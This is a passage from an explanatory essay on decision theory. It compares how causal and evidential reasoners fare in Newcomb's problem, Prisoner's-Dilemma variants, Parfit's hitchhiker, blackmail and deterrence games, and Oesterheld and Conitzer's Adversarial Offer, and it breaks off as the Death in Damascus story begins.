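# How causal decision theory can be exploited in anonymous one-shot games, and what repetition and reputation change

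## The games, the theory and what counts as exploitation

Causal decision theory is a rule for choosing under uncertainty. An agent who follows it treats everything its acts cannot affect as fixed, and picks the act with the best expected effects. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis developed the rule in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes. Its main rival is evidential decision theory, whose followers pick the act that would be the best news about the world. Sjölander (2026) observes in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which is right.

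One long-standing objection to causal decision theory is that people who know an agent follows it can predict the agent's choices and act on the prediction before the agent moves. The agent sometimes misses a benefit it might have had as a result, or loses money it already held. How much it loses depends on the game and on what the players can find out about each other.

### The donation game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. Payoffs cover everything a player cares about, so if a player enjoys being generous, their payoffs already include that enjoyment.

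In the donation game, two players, Ruth and Carl, choose at the same time. Each can give up 1 so that the other gets 3, or keep the 1. The table lists Ruth's payoff first.

| | Carl gives | Carl keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ruth keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Carl gives, Ruth gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Carl keeps, she gets −1 by giving and 0 by keeping. Keeping is therefore a dominant option for Ruth, meaning that it is better whatever Carl does, in this case by 1. The same holds for Carl. So both keep and each gets 0, although each would have got 2 if both had given. Mutual keeping is also the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice.

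The donation game is a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player has a dominant option, but both do worse if they both take it than if neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) traces the dilemma to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The donation game keeps the arithmetic short because a player always gives up 1 by cooperating, whereas in other Prisoner's Dilemmas the amount can depend on what the other player does.

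### Two ways to weigh the same outcomes

The puzzle about the boxes is Newcomb's problem. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. Suppose the agent knows that she is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two.

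| | She forecast one box | She forecast both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *a* be an act, and let K range over the states of the world that the act cannot affect, which here are the two forecasts the predictor may have made. Let u(a, K) be the value of doing *a* in state K, and P the agent's degree of belief. The causal theory ranks acts by

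U(a) = Σ P(K) u(a, K)

and the evidential theory ranks them by

V(a) = Σ P(K | a) u(a, K).

The outcomes and their values are the same in both formulas. Only the weights differ: U uses the probability of each state as the agent now sees it, and V uses the probability of each state on the supposition that the agent in fact does *a*. The evidential calculation for Newcomb's problem, in dollars, is

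V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

An evidential reasoner takes one box. For the causal calculation, write p for the agent's present probability that the million is in the box. Then

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

Whatever p is, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is exactly 1,000 higher than from taking only the opaque box. An agent that is quite sure it will take both boxes should put p at about 0.01, which makes the expected payoffs about 10,000 for the opaque box alone and 11,000 for both. So a causal reasoner who understands the situation expects to find the opaque box empty, and takes both boxes anyway.

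The restriction on K matters because the formula for U can give the wrong result when the states depend on the agent's act. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same problem with the states "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". Assigning them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 gives a U of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, so causal reasoning appears to favour one box. But the agent's act affects whether the forecast is right, since once the forecast has been made, switching from one box to two makes a right forecast wrong. For this reason, Lewis took the K's to be full statements of how the things an agent cares about depend on its present acts, and Skyrms took them to be full statements of the relevant factors outside the agent's influence. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, argues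 that these and the other founding versions of the theory agree under fairly mild assumptions.

V and U can differ only if the act is evidence about K. Ellery Eells used this point to defend evidential theory. He argued that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already knows what the predictor based its forecast on. Its choice then adds no further evidence about the forecast, so P(K | a) equals P(K) and the evidential reasoner also takes both boxes. Critics reply that many agents lack such self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory notes that the defence also fails if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

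### A dilemma against someone similar

Newcomb's problem looks like a fantasy, and for a while some philosophers dismissed it on that ground. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that it is an everyday situation in disguise. In his version of the dilemma each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner declines the thousand. (Subtract $1,000 from every payoff and this is a donation game with a cost of 1,000 and a benefit of 1,000,000.)

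He reduces Newcomb's problem to conditions under which the fellow prisoner can take the predictor's place. The agent must have no influence over whether the million arrives, and its arrival must depend on some process whose outcome could support a forecast of the agent's choice. The process may run before, during or after the choice, and nobody need make a forecast from it. One such process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of the predicament to see what it does. The most readily available replica of a person is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner.

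The other prisoner will usually be a poor replica of the agent, but Lewis showed that even a poor replica can be enough to make an evidential reasoner decline the thousand. The reasoner declines when the average of two probabilities exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the thousand divided by the million. These are its probability that the two choices will match given that it takes the thousand, and its probability that they will match given that it declines. The threshold is therefore 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. In the donation game, where r is 1/3, it is 2/3. Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that the other prisoner would do the same as he did, because his choice has no effect on the other's.

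The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel disputed how widely the argument applies. In *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, Sobel (1991) restated his view that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems side by side. His counterexample, which Badici (2023) sets out in detail in *Prisoner’s Dilemma and Newcomb’s Problem*, also works for the donation game. Suppose Ruth is nearly certain that she will keep and, from what she knows about Carl alone, nearly certain that he will keep too. She is then nearly certain that they will choose alike. But her giving would be no evidence that Carl will give, so V agrees with U and she keeps on either theory.

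Badici accepts the example but denies that it damages Lewis's argument, which based the equivalence on the players' similar reasoning rather than on their matching choices. Lewis also allowed that a dilemma in which the two theories agree might still deserve to be called a Newcomb problem, so much of the dispute is about the name. Sobel's example still shows that two players can be sure to act alike without either one's choice being evidence about the other's.

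José Luis Bermúdez raised a more radical objection. He argued that if the players are confident that they will match, they cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which their choices differ, so they are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Badici answers that Lewis's argument only needs a match to be slightly more likely than chance, which leaves all four outcomes open. Bermúdez also objected that Newcomb's predictor is not really a player because she has no preferences over the outcomes. Badici's reply that she must at least prefer true forecasts to false ones seems weak. But a predictor can have a stake in the outcome, and anyone who exploits a causal reasoner is such a predictor. Sobel described versions of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has a stake. She and the agent would both prefer that the agent take one box and she forecast it, but in equilibrium the agent takes two and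 she forecasts two.

### What "anonymous one-shot" runs together

People often discuss the Prisoner's Dilemma as a single anonymous encounter between strangers. That description combines three features of a game that can vary separately: whether the same players meet again, whether others can trace conduct to the player responsible, and whether others can tell how a player is disposed to act before making their own moves.

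Players can repeat a game and still be anonymous. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* describes an experiment in which participants played twenty rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma for lottery tickets. To rule out concern for reputation, the researchers kept participants anonymous to each other and to the experimenters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma reports that when players meet repeatedly but keep no record of particular partners, theorists treat each meeting as a one-shot game. A player who never meets the same partner twice can still have a record that others see, as a trader with public ratings does.

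Playing only once does not by itself make a player unreadable, because a stranger may still give something away. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, had students who had never met talk in groups of three, then play unannounced one-shot dilemmas in pairs and guess what the others had chosen. Their guesses did no better than chance, though not because the game was one-shot. Of the people who later watched the conversations on video, only those who did not know that a game was coming approached better-than-chance accuracy.

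An unreadable causal reasoner is safe in the donation game. Let q be Ruth's probability that Carl gives. Then U(give) = 3q − 1 and U(keep) = 3q, so she keeps at every value of q. Her payoff is 3 if Carl gives and 0 if he keeps, so she never does worse than if they had not met. She would not have done better as a giver either. Carl cannot tell what she is going to do, so he would treat a giver exactly as he treats her, and the giver would end up with 1 less. Two unreadable causal reasoners both miss the payoff of 2 they would get if both gave, but neither could have reached it by changing alone.

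The problem arises when Carl can predict Ruth's choice. In this version he moves first, and she sees what he did before she chooses. If Carl gives, Ruth gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving back, so as a causal reasoner she keeps. Carl foresees this and gives nothing, and both end with 0. If he could have foreseen that Ruth would give back, he would have given, and each would have had 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Hume's example of two farmers in this position. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. Neither helps the other, because each knows that the other has no motive to return the favour, and both lose their harvests.

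Hume's farmers are neighbours, but each needs to know only the other's motives and that the other acts on them, and a stranger could know this too. If Carl knows that everybody in a town is a causal reasoner, he can predict the choice of a townsman he has never met. The being in Nozick's story has likewise often correctly predicted the choices of other people, many of them similar to the chooser. Anonymity doesn't protect people from this kind of prediction. If a rare townsman would return the gift, anonymity can even harm him, because he can't show that he would and Carl gives him nothing either.

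### Missed gains, concessions and losing deals

A *missed gain* is the mildest thing that can happen to a predictable agent. The agent gets less than an agent of another disposition would have got from the same player, but ends up with no less than it had before. Ruth's 0 instead of 2 is a missed gain, as is the two-boxer's thousand instead of a million. Defenders of the causal theory deny that such cases count against it. Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that there was no million for the two-boxers to take when they made their choice, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

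Lewis did not expect this reply to persuade his opponents, and he gave a proof that helps explain why. He imagined a predictor who instead leaves a million only for people who choose irrationally by the *evidential* standard. Such a predictor can exist only if she keeps her policy secret. Once people believe that a certain choice earns the million, making it is excellent news, so it is the evidentially rational choice. Predictors can therefore openly reward departures from causal decision theory but not from evidential decision theory. Lewis called the result a standoff. A missed gain is also an odd sort of exploitation, since nobody has to profit from it, and Carl ends at 0 too.

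In an *extracted concession*, the other player does profit, by using the forecast to make giving way the agent's best remaining act. Suppose that Carl, at a small cost to himself, can set up a device that will take 3 from Ruth unless she pays him 1, and that he cannot switch it off afterwards. Once the device is running, paying leaves Ruth at −1 and refusing leaves her at −3, so she pays. If Carl had expected her to refuse, he would have had no reason to build it. Ruth can no longer guarantee herself at least 0, as she could in the donation game, because Carl now has a way to hurt her and a forecast that makes it worth using.

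A *voluntary payment for a losing deal* requires no threat. The agent can walk away at no cost, yet it buys because the causal formula ranks the deal above walking away, even though the deal loses money on average against this predictor. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) constructs two such cases. In the first, a causal reasoner faces a single choice and takes an option with an expected loss. The second extends the scenario into a Dutch book, a series of transactions that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together guarantee a loss. Lewis's answer about the missing million is much harder to give here, because nobody had put any riches out of the agent's reach and the agent could have avoided the loss by declining.

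## What a predictable causal reasoner loses in a single encounter

### A ride out of the desert

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a man whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other driver there, a stranger, would take him home for a large reward, but the man has no money with him and can only promise to pay when they arrive. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows he would break the promise. Because he cannot lie convincingly, the stranger can tell, and the man spends the night in the desert.

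Parfit's target was the theory that it is irrational to act against one's own interests, not causal decision theory. Decision theorists have since applied his story, with higher stakes, to their own theories. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the traveller is dying, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, the fare is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Suppose that Ruth, a causal reasoner, is the traveller and Carl is the driver. We can solve their game by backward induction, working out the last choice first and then each earlier choice in light of the later ones.

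Carl will drive Ruth out of the desert only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 when they reach the city. By the time she is at a cash machine there, she will already have had the ride, and refusing to pay can't undo it. Paying would gain her nothing, so she would not pay. Both of them can work this out in the desert. If Ruth promised to pay, she would be lying, and Carl would almost certainly notice, so he leaves her there.

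Ruth would gain a great deal if she could decide now to pay later, but Parfit rejected this solution because people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do. Carl rescues her only in the 1% of cases where he misses the lie, so she loses $990,000 on average compared with a free ride. If he also doubts an honest promise 1% of the time, a traveller who really would pay loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,990.

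### How accurate the forecast has to be

Hardly anyone can spot a lie 99% of the time, so it matters how much accuracy the result needs. Let Ruth and Carl play the donation game, choosing at the same time, and let Carl give exactly when he predicts that Ruth will give. (With the payoffs in the table he would do better to keep whatever he predicted, so he must be following a policy, as Newcomb's predictor does.) He predicts correctly with probability q, whether Ruth is disposed to give or to keep. A giver always pays c and receives b when Carl is right. A keeper pays nothing and receives b when he is wrong. Their average payoffs are

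giver: qb − c

keeper: (1 − q)b.

The giver does better when (2q − 1)b > c, that is, when

2q − 1 > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a giver averages more than a keeper only if q exceeds 2/3. At q = 0.9, a giver averages 1.7 and a keeper 0.3. At q = 0.6, a giver averages 0.8 and a keeper 1.2.

The quantity 2q − 1 equals q − (1 − q), the probability that Carl gives to a giver minus the probability that he gives to a keeper. Without that difference, a high rate of correct forecasts doesn't help a giver. In a town where 95% of people keep, Carl could predict "keep" for everyone and be right 95% of the time, and a giver would get nothing from him.

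In Newcomb's problem, the prizes are $1,000 and $1,000,000, so c/b is 0.001 and one-boxers do better on average when the predictor's accuracy, q, exceeds 0.5005. Both thresholds match those Lewis derived for an evidential reasoner in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Causal theorists can accept this calculation because it compares the average payoffs of two dispositions and does not settle which act is rational after the prediction has been made.

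If Carl moves first and Ruth sees what he did, a cooperative Ruth gives only when she has received something. She then averages 2q, compared with 3(1 − q) for a keeper, so the threshold falls to 3/5. Carl also no longer needs a special policy, because he gains by giving whenever he thinks the chance of a return is above 1/3. The desert ride has the same structure. Because the fare is so small compared with the value of rescue, an honest traveller does better than a dishonest one as soon as the driver is slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

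### Low offers, blackmail and failed deterrence

Carl gained nothing from foreseeing that Ruth would keep or would not pay, but in an ultimatum game he profits from his forecast. He has $10 to divide and makes Ruth one offer. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Once Carl has offered a cent, Ruth, a causal reasoner who cares only about money, accepts it because a cent is more than nothing. Carl knows this, so he offers the cent and keeps $9.99. If he knew that she would refuse anything below $5, he would offer $5, since half is better for him than nothing.

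A known refuser can demand more than half. Parfit describes people who always carry out their threats, even when doing so is worse for them, dealing with others who never act against their own interests. The threateners can demand the largest share of any joint gain by threatening not to cooperate otherwise. But the disposition helps only if the other player detects it. If Carl cannot tell refusers from accepters and offers everyone $4, a responder who holds out for $5 gets nothing instead of $4.

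Refusal can lead to a much larger loss in blackmail. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case in which refusing exposes both the secret and the blackmail, so both parties suffer. Suppose Carl has discovered a secret about Ruth, who would lose 100 if it came out. He can demand 10 for his silence, but he would lose 5 if he were exposed as a blackmailer. Once he makes the demand, Ruth can lose 10 or lose 100, so she pays. Carl foresees this and makes the demand. If he had expected her to refuse, he would have expected to lose 5 and would have left her alone.

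If Carl misreads people with probability 1 − q, a refuser loses 100(1 − q) on average, because she loses 100 whenever he mistakes her for a payer. A payer loses 10 whenever he reads her correctly, or 10q on average. Refusing is therefore the better disposition only if q exceeds 10/11, about 91%. A refuser loses 100 every time she faces a blackmailer who cannot read people at all and makes his demand because most people pay.

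Deterrence reverses the roles, because Ruth now wants others to believe her threat. Carl can seize some of Ruth's property, which is worth 5 to each of them. She could then retaliate, losing 1 more herself and making him lose 10. In a single encounter, retaliation is useful only as a deterrent, and once Carl has attacked, it is too late to deter him. Retaliating would leave Ruth at −6 instead of −5, so she does nothing. Carl foresees this and attacks. If he had known her to be vengeful, he would have left her property alone, and she would not have had to retaliate.

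The table gives Ruth's payoff under each disposition when Carl reads her correctly and when he mistakes her for the opposite type. The last column gives the accuracy above which the alternative disposition does better on average than the causal reasoner's, assuming Carl is equally accurate about both dispositions.

| Alternative disposition | Alternative: read / misread | Causal reasoner: read / misread | Accuracy needed |
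|---|---|---|---|
| Give, both moving at once | 2 / −1 | 0 / 3 | 0.667 |
| Return a gift already received | 2 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 0.600 |
| Refuse any offer below $5 | 5 / 0 | 0.01 / 5 | 0.501 |
| Refuse blackmail | 0 / −100 | −10 / 0 | 0.909 |
| Retaliate after an attack | 0 / −6 | −5 / 0 | 0.545 |

The required accuracy differs between rows because misreadings change the payoffs by different amounts. In every row, the odds of a correct reading, q/(1 − q), must exceed the gap between the two misread payoffs divided by the gap between the two correctly read ones. For blackmail, these gaps are 100 and 10, so the odds must exceed 10 to 1. People who ignore threats therefore depend on others reading them accurately, and the accuracy they need is highest when the threatened harm is large and the demand is small.

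### Transparent boxes and the evidential reasoner

An evidential reasoner would also suffer most of these losses. Ruth has already seen Carl's offer or demand when she answers it, so her answer is no longer evidence about whether he would make it, and V and U agree. An evidential reasoner therefore takes the cent, pays the blackmailer, lets the attack go unpunished and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, refuses to pay the driver after reaching the city.

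*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The first box holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing the million there. An agent who sees the million is certain to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the second, so causal and evidential decision theory both favour taking both. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty. If she is 99% accurate, agents who follow either theory average $11,000. Agents who would take only the second box on seeing the million, but would take the thousand on seeing the second box empty, average $990,010.

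Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the hitchhiker's problem in a different form. Filling the box corresponds to giving the ride, and leaving the thousand to paying the fare. They find it odd that people who would pay the driver often want to take both boxes, and suggest that the reason may be the moral overtones of the desert story, where a traveller who doesn't pay betrays a rescuer.

The two reasoners do differ over whether to look in the opaque box. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells lets the agent inspect it before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without inspecting it. A causal reasoner looks and takes both boxes whatever it finds. An evidential reasoner knows that it would take both boxes if it looked, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty, and only the opaque box if it didn't. With a 90% reliable predictor, it expects $101,000 if it looks and $900,000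 before the fee if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $799,000 to choose without looking.

In another case, a blackmail problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, only the evidential reasoner pays. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to her in just two cases: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Given the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound, so an evidential reasoner pays. A causal reasoner refuses because paying cannot affect whether there are termites. The evidential reasoner's house is no less likely to have termites than the causal reasoner's, but she gets the letter whenever her house is sound and pays $1,000 each time.

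### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The title of Lewis's paper is the taunt that one-boxers direct at two-boxers: if they are so smart, why aren't they rich? Wells distinguishes two arguments based on this taunt. The first is that the rational act is the one with the highest expected return, which in Newcomb's problem is taking one box. This argument assumes its conclusion, because the expected return here is V, and causal theorists deny that V is the quantity to maximise. The second, better argument is an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer on average, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally while two-boxers do not.

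Causal theorists explain the gap as Lewis did, by saying that one-boxers had better options. Wells traces this reply to Gibbard and Harper and notes that the philosopher James Joyce also endorsed it. Wells's own illustration replaces the predictor with an observer who looks at each agent's eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if she judges them to be blue. Blue-eyed Blue takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green-eyed Green takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is much richer but throws away $1,000 a month, while Green could not have done better. On this view, two-boxers are in Green's position. A predictor who relies on a brain scan rewards people for a feature of their brains that, by the time they choose, they can no more change than the colour of their eyes.

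Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the cases are alike. They agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they reach decisions. But they say Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects the agent to do, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. They also object that saying the predictor "rewards irrationality" assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the question at issue. The disagreement is about what an agent controls. One-boxers think the forecast tracks their choice in a way that eye colour does not. Causal theorists point out that neither can change at the moment of choice.

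Much of the dispute is therefore about which agents it is fair to compare. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019) is a dialogue on this question between a one-boxer and a two-boxer on a game show, with $10,000 in the transparent box and a 90% reliable predictor. Over many rounds, the one-boxer averages $900,000 and the two-boxer $110,000. But the two-boxer asks what each would have earned from the other's run of boxes. Two-boxing would have averaged $910,000 on the one-boxer's run, and one-boxing $100,000 on the two-boxer's, so two-boxing earns $10,000 more on either run.

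The two-boxer also has an example that is hard for the one-boxer to answer. Both had earlier faced a pair of transparent cups, found the left one empty, and taken the $10 from the right one. Another contestant, Fred, saw $100 in the left cup, took only that, and left the $10 behind. Fred went home richer than either of them, yet the one-boxer agrees that he should have taken the $10 too. The one-boxer replies that Fred had different evidence and so faced a different choice. But she then has to explain why a difference in evidence makes two choices different while a difference in the contents of the boxes does not.

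In a later post, also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz concludes that nobody can settle this without begging the question. Evidential theorists count two people as facing the same choice if they have the same information. Causal theorists also require everything outside the agents' control to be the same, including the contents of the boxes. People who would leave the thousand even when they can see the million must hold that someone looking at a full box faces the same choice as someone looking at an empty one. Each side's followers come out richest when people are compared by that side's own standard. This fits Lewis's verdict of a standoff.

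Weatherson (2024) adds in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that an evidential theorist who relies on average wealth will sometimes lose by that measure. In his game, only the chooser sees how a fair coin lands. The chooser says "up" or "down", and a demon who has predicted the chooser's strategy then guesses how the coin fell. On heads, "up" is the better choice on any theory, and it pays 40 if the demon guesses right and 400 if he guesses wrong. On tails, an evidential reasoner says "down". The demon expects this strategy, so he can work out from the chooser's word how the coin fell. The chooser therefore earns 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. A chooser who follows a version of causal theory that Gallow has defended says "up" both times. The demon then learns nothing about the coin and has to guess at random, and the chooser averages 127.

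Weatherson does not offer this as a case against evidential theory. If the 400 were any sum below 60, the evidential reasoner would have the higher average wealth, although causal and evidential theory disagree only about what to say on tails, where that sum cannot be won. So a comparison of average wealth can depend on a payoff that is irrelevant to the disputed choice. This seems a strong reason not to use such averages to decide between the two theories. But the losses are still just as large, and an agent who expects to meet good predictors still has reason to care about them.

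### Judging an act by the disposition behind it

Some philosophers have drawn a bolder conclusion from the hitchhiker and the blackmail victim. They hold that if an agent does best by being disposed to pay or to refuse, then it is rational to do so when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory has this result, argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had.

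Schwarz rejects this with a simple case. A blackmailer who predicts people extremely well, though not infallibly, demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet about an indiscretion that would ruin the victim. The victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Surely, he says, the victim should pay. This victim has already received the demand, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", even if people who refuse seldom receive such demands. He concedes that his opponents will disagree and that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

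His numbers make the case for refusal look weaker than it needs to. If ruin is equivalent to losing $1,000,000, the blackmail formula given earlier puts the required accuracy at 1,000,000/1,000,001. If the blackmailer misreads more than about one person in a million, someone who judged dispositions purely by their average results would also want to be a payer. With a demand of $100,000, the required accuracy drops to 10/11, so the two ways of judging the act conflict against a good predictor.

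Schwarz also questions whether refusers do better. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better. Refusers come out ahead only if one also counts the demands they never received. He grants that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count them, but the best design depends on which other agents it will meet. If someone punished refusers and offered causal reasoners good terms, the engineer would build a causal reasoner.

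Parfit had tested the same inference with a story about two people on a desert island. One always carries out his threats, and he enslaves the other by threatening to explode a bomb that would kill them both. The slave makes himself disposed to ignore all threats and lets his master see this, so the threats stop. One day the master forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit holds that it was rational to acquire the disposition, given how wretched slavery was and how small the risk. But he thinks it was irrational to refuse the coconut, knowing that refusal meant death and helped nobody.

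Many causal theorists take the same view of Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory says it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is not itself rational. On this view, a two-boxer may have prepared badly but still makes the best choice available in that position.

Changing what an agent wants can also make it refuse blackmail. Schwarz observes that a causal reasoner with enough pride would rather bring the blackmailer down than pay, and that someone who cares about a fellow prisoner's sentence as much as their own has a reason to stay silent. These agents still choose the act whose expected effects they value most, so a blackmailer who predicts them correctly has nothing to gain from a demand. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically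 never arise.

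## Offers built so that a causal reasoner pays to lose

Newcomb's problem may be rare, and nobody gains by setting it up. The predictor gives the player money whether she takes one box or both, though she gets less if she takes both. A causal reasoner has more to fear from people who can profit by predicting her, since they have a reason to seek her out.

Carl cannot make that profit by charging Ruth to play Newcomb's problem. She knows she will take both boxes, so if the predictor is right 99% of the time, she expects to win $11,000 and will pay no more than that to enter. If the predictor is perfect, she will pay at most $1,000, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out. Her valuation is accurate because she has not chosen yet, so she treats her future choice as evidence about the prediction, as an onlooker would. To make her lose money, Carl needs an offer that looks better to her when she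 chooses than it is worth on average.

If people can make money from causal reasoners, some will make them such offers. This would also weaken a common reason for ignoring Newcomb's problem, which is that the chance of ever meeting the predictor is negligible. Even someone who thinks it rational to take one box might keep causal decision theory for that reason.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Adversarial Offer*, Carl sells two closed boxes at $1 each, and Ruth may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday he predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box that he expected her not to buy, so both boxes contain money if he expected her to buy neither, and only one does if he expected her to buy the other. Ruth and Carl agree that his prediction is right with probability 0.75. Ruth has no coin or similar device whose outcome he can't predict, and she values a gamble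 at its average payoff.

Let p₁ and p₂ be Ruth's probabilities, before she decides, that Carl expected her to buy the first box and the second box. The first box contains money unless he expected her to buy it, and likewise for the second, so

U(box 1) = 3(1 − p₁) − 1

U(box 2) = 3(1 − p₂) − 1.

Since p₁ and p₂ cannot add up to more than 1, at least one of them is 1/2 or less. The box with the lower probability therefore has a U of at least 3 × 1/2 − 1, or $0.50. Declining has a U of 0, so by the causal formula, Ruth should buy a box whatever she believes about the prediction.

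Whichever box she buys, there is a 75% chance that Carl foresaw it and left that box empty. Her average result is

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25.

Carl makes 25 cents per sale. An evidential reasoner uses this second calculation when deciding, and buys nothing. Ruth accepts it only after she has paid, when she can use her purchase as evidence, and she then values the box at 75 cents. She could have foreseen this regret, but that would not have changed the calculation that led her to buy.

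Carl can do this with any accuracy above one half if he adjusts the prize. If he is right with probability *a* and the prize is X, one of the boxes has a U of at least X/2 − 1, which is positive when X is more than 2. Ruth's average result is (1 − a)X − 1, which is negative when X is less than 1/(1 − a). When a = 0.55, any prize between $2 and $2.22 meets both conditions. With a prize of $2.10, one box has a U of at least 5 cents, while Ruth loses 5.5 cents on average.

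| Carl's accuracy | Prizes that work | Example | U of the better box, at least | Ruth's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $2.00 to $2.04 | $2.02 | +$0.01 | −$0.01 |
| 0.55 | $2.00 to $2.22 | $2.10 | +$0.05 | −$0.055 |
| 0.75 | $2.00 to $4.00 | $3.00 | +$0.50 | −$0.25 |
| 0.90 | $2.00 to $10.00 | $5.00 | +$1.50 | −$0.50 |

The threshold is one half because Ruth always buys one of two boxes, so Carl would be right half the time by guessing. But a small advantage over guessing earns him little. At an accuracy of 0.55, he can make at most 10 cents per sale.

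### Paying to avoid the offer

Ruth loses money on average in the Adversarial Offer, but she sometimes wins $2. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the loss certain by adding an earlier choice. Carl makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells Ruth he will cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. She cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

On Monday, Ruth knows she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance. That purchase is still in the future, so she values it as an onlooker would, at −$0.25. Paying $0.20 is better, so she pays. She could have kept all her money by refusing on both days. This is a money pump as Johan Gustafsson defines it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, because the agent pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

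The trouble comes from Tuesday's reasoning, because an evidential reasoner who knew she would switch to the causal formula on Tuesday would also pay on Monday. Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* describes a similar conflict between present and future choices. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000, and a brain scan has already predicted which box the agent will end up taking. She may take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. A causal reasoner choosing now thinks one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding the million. If the scanner's operators put the million in the box they expect her to leave, she expects her later self to pick the empty one, so she turns down the free $1,000.

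Causal theorists can reply that changing one's mind over time is not always irrational. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, Ruth would pay to bind herself to taking one box, but afterwards she takes both because she can no longer influence the prediction. An evidential reasoner changes its mind in the same way once it sees inside transparent boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in both cases something happens in between that explains the change. Here Carl made his prediction before Monday, and Ruth learns nothing new about it before Tuesday. The only difference is that a future choice has become a present one, which seems a poor reason to give up 20 cents.

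Ruth still loses if somebody else makes the prediction, fills the boxes and hands them to Carl closed. This answers another objection, that Carl has an unfair advantage because he knows what he predicted.

### Death in Damascus, the Frustrater and a repeated game

The Adversarial Offer derives from a story that Gibbard and Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, as Brad Armendt recounts in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him they have an appointment the next day. Death's book, written weeks earlier, names the city where he will find the man, and it is never wrong. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo.

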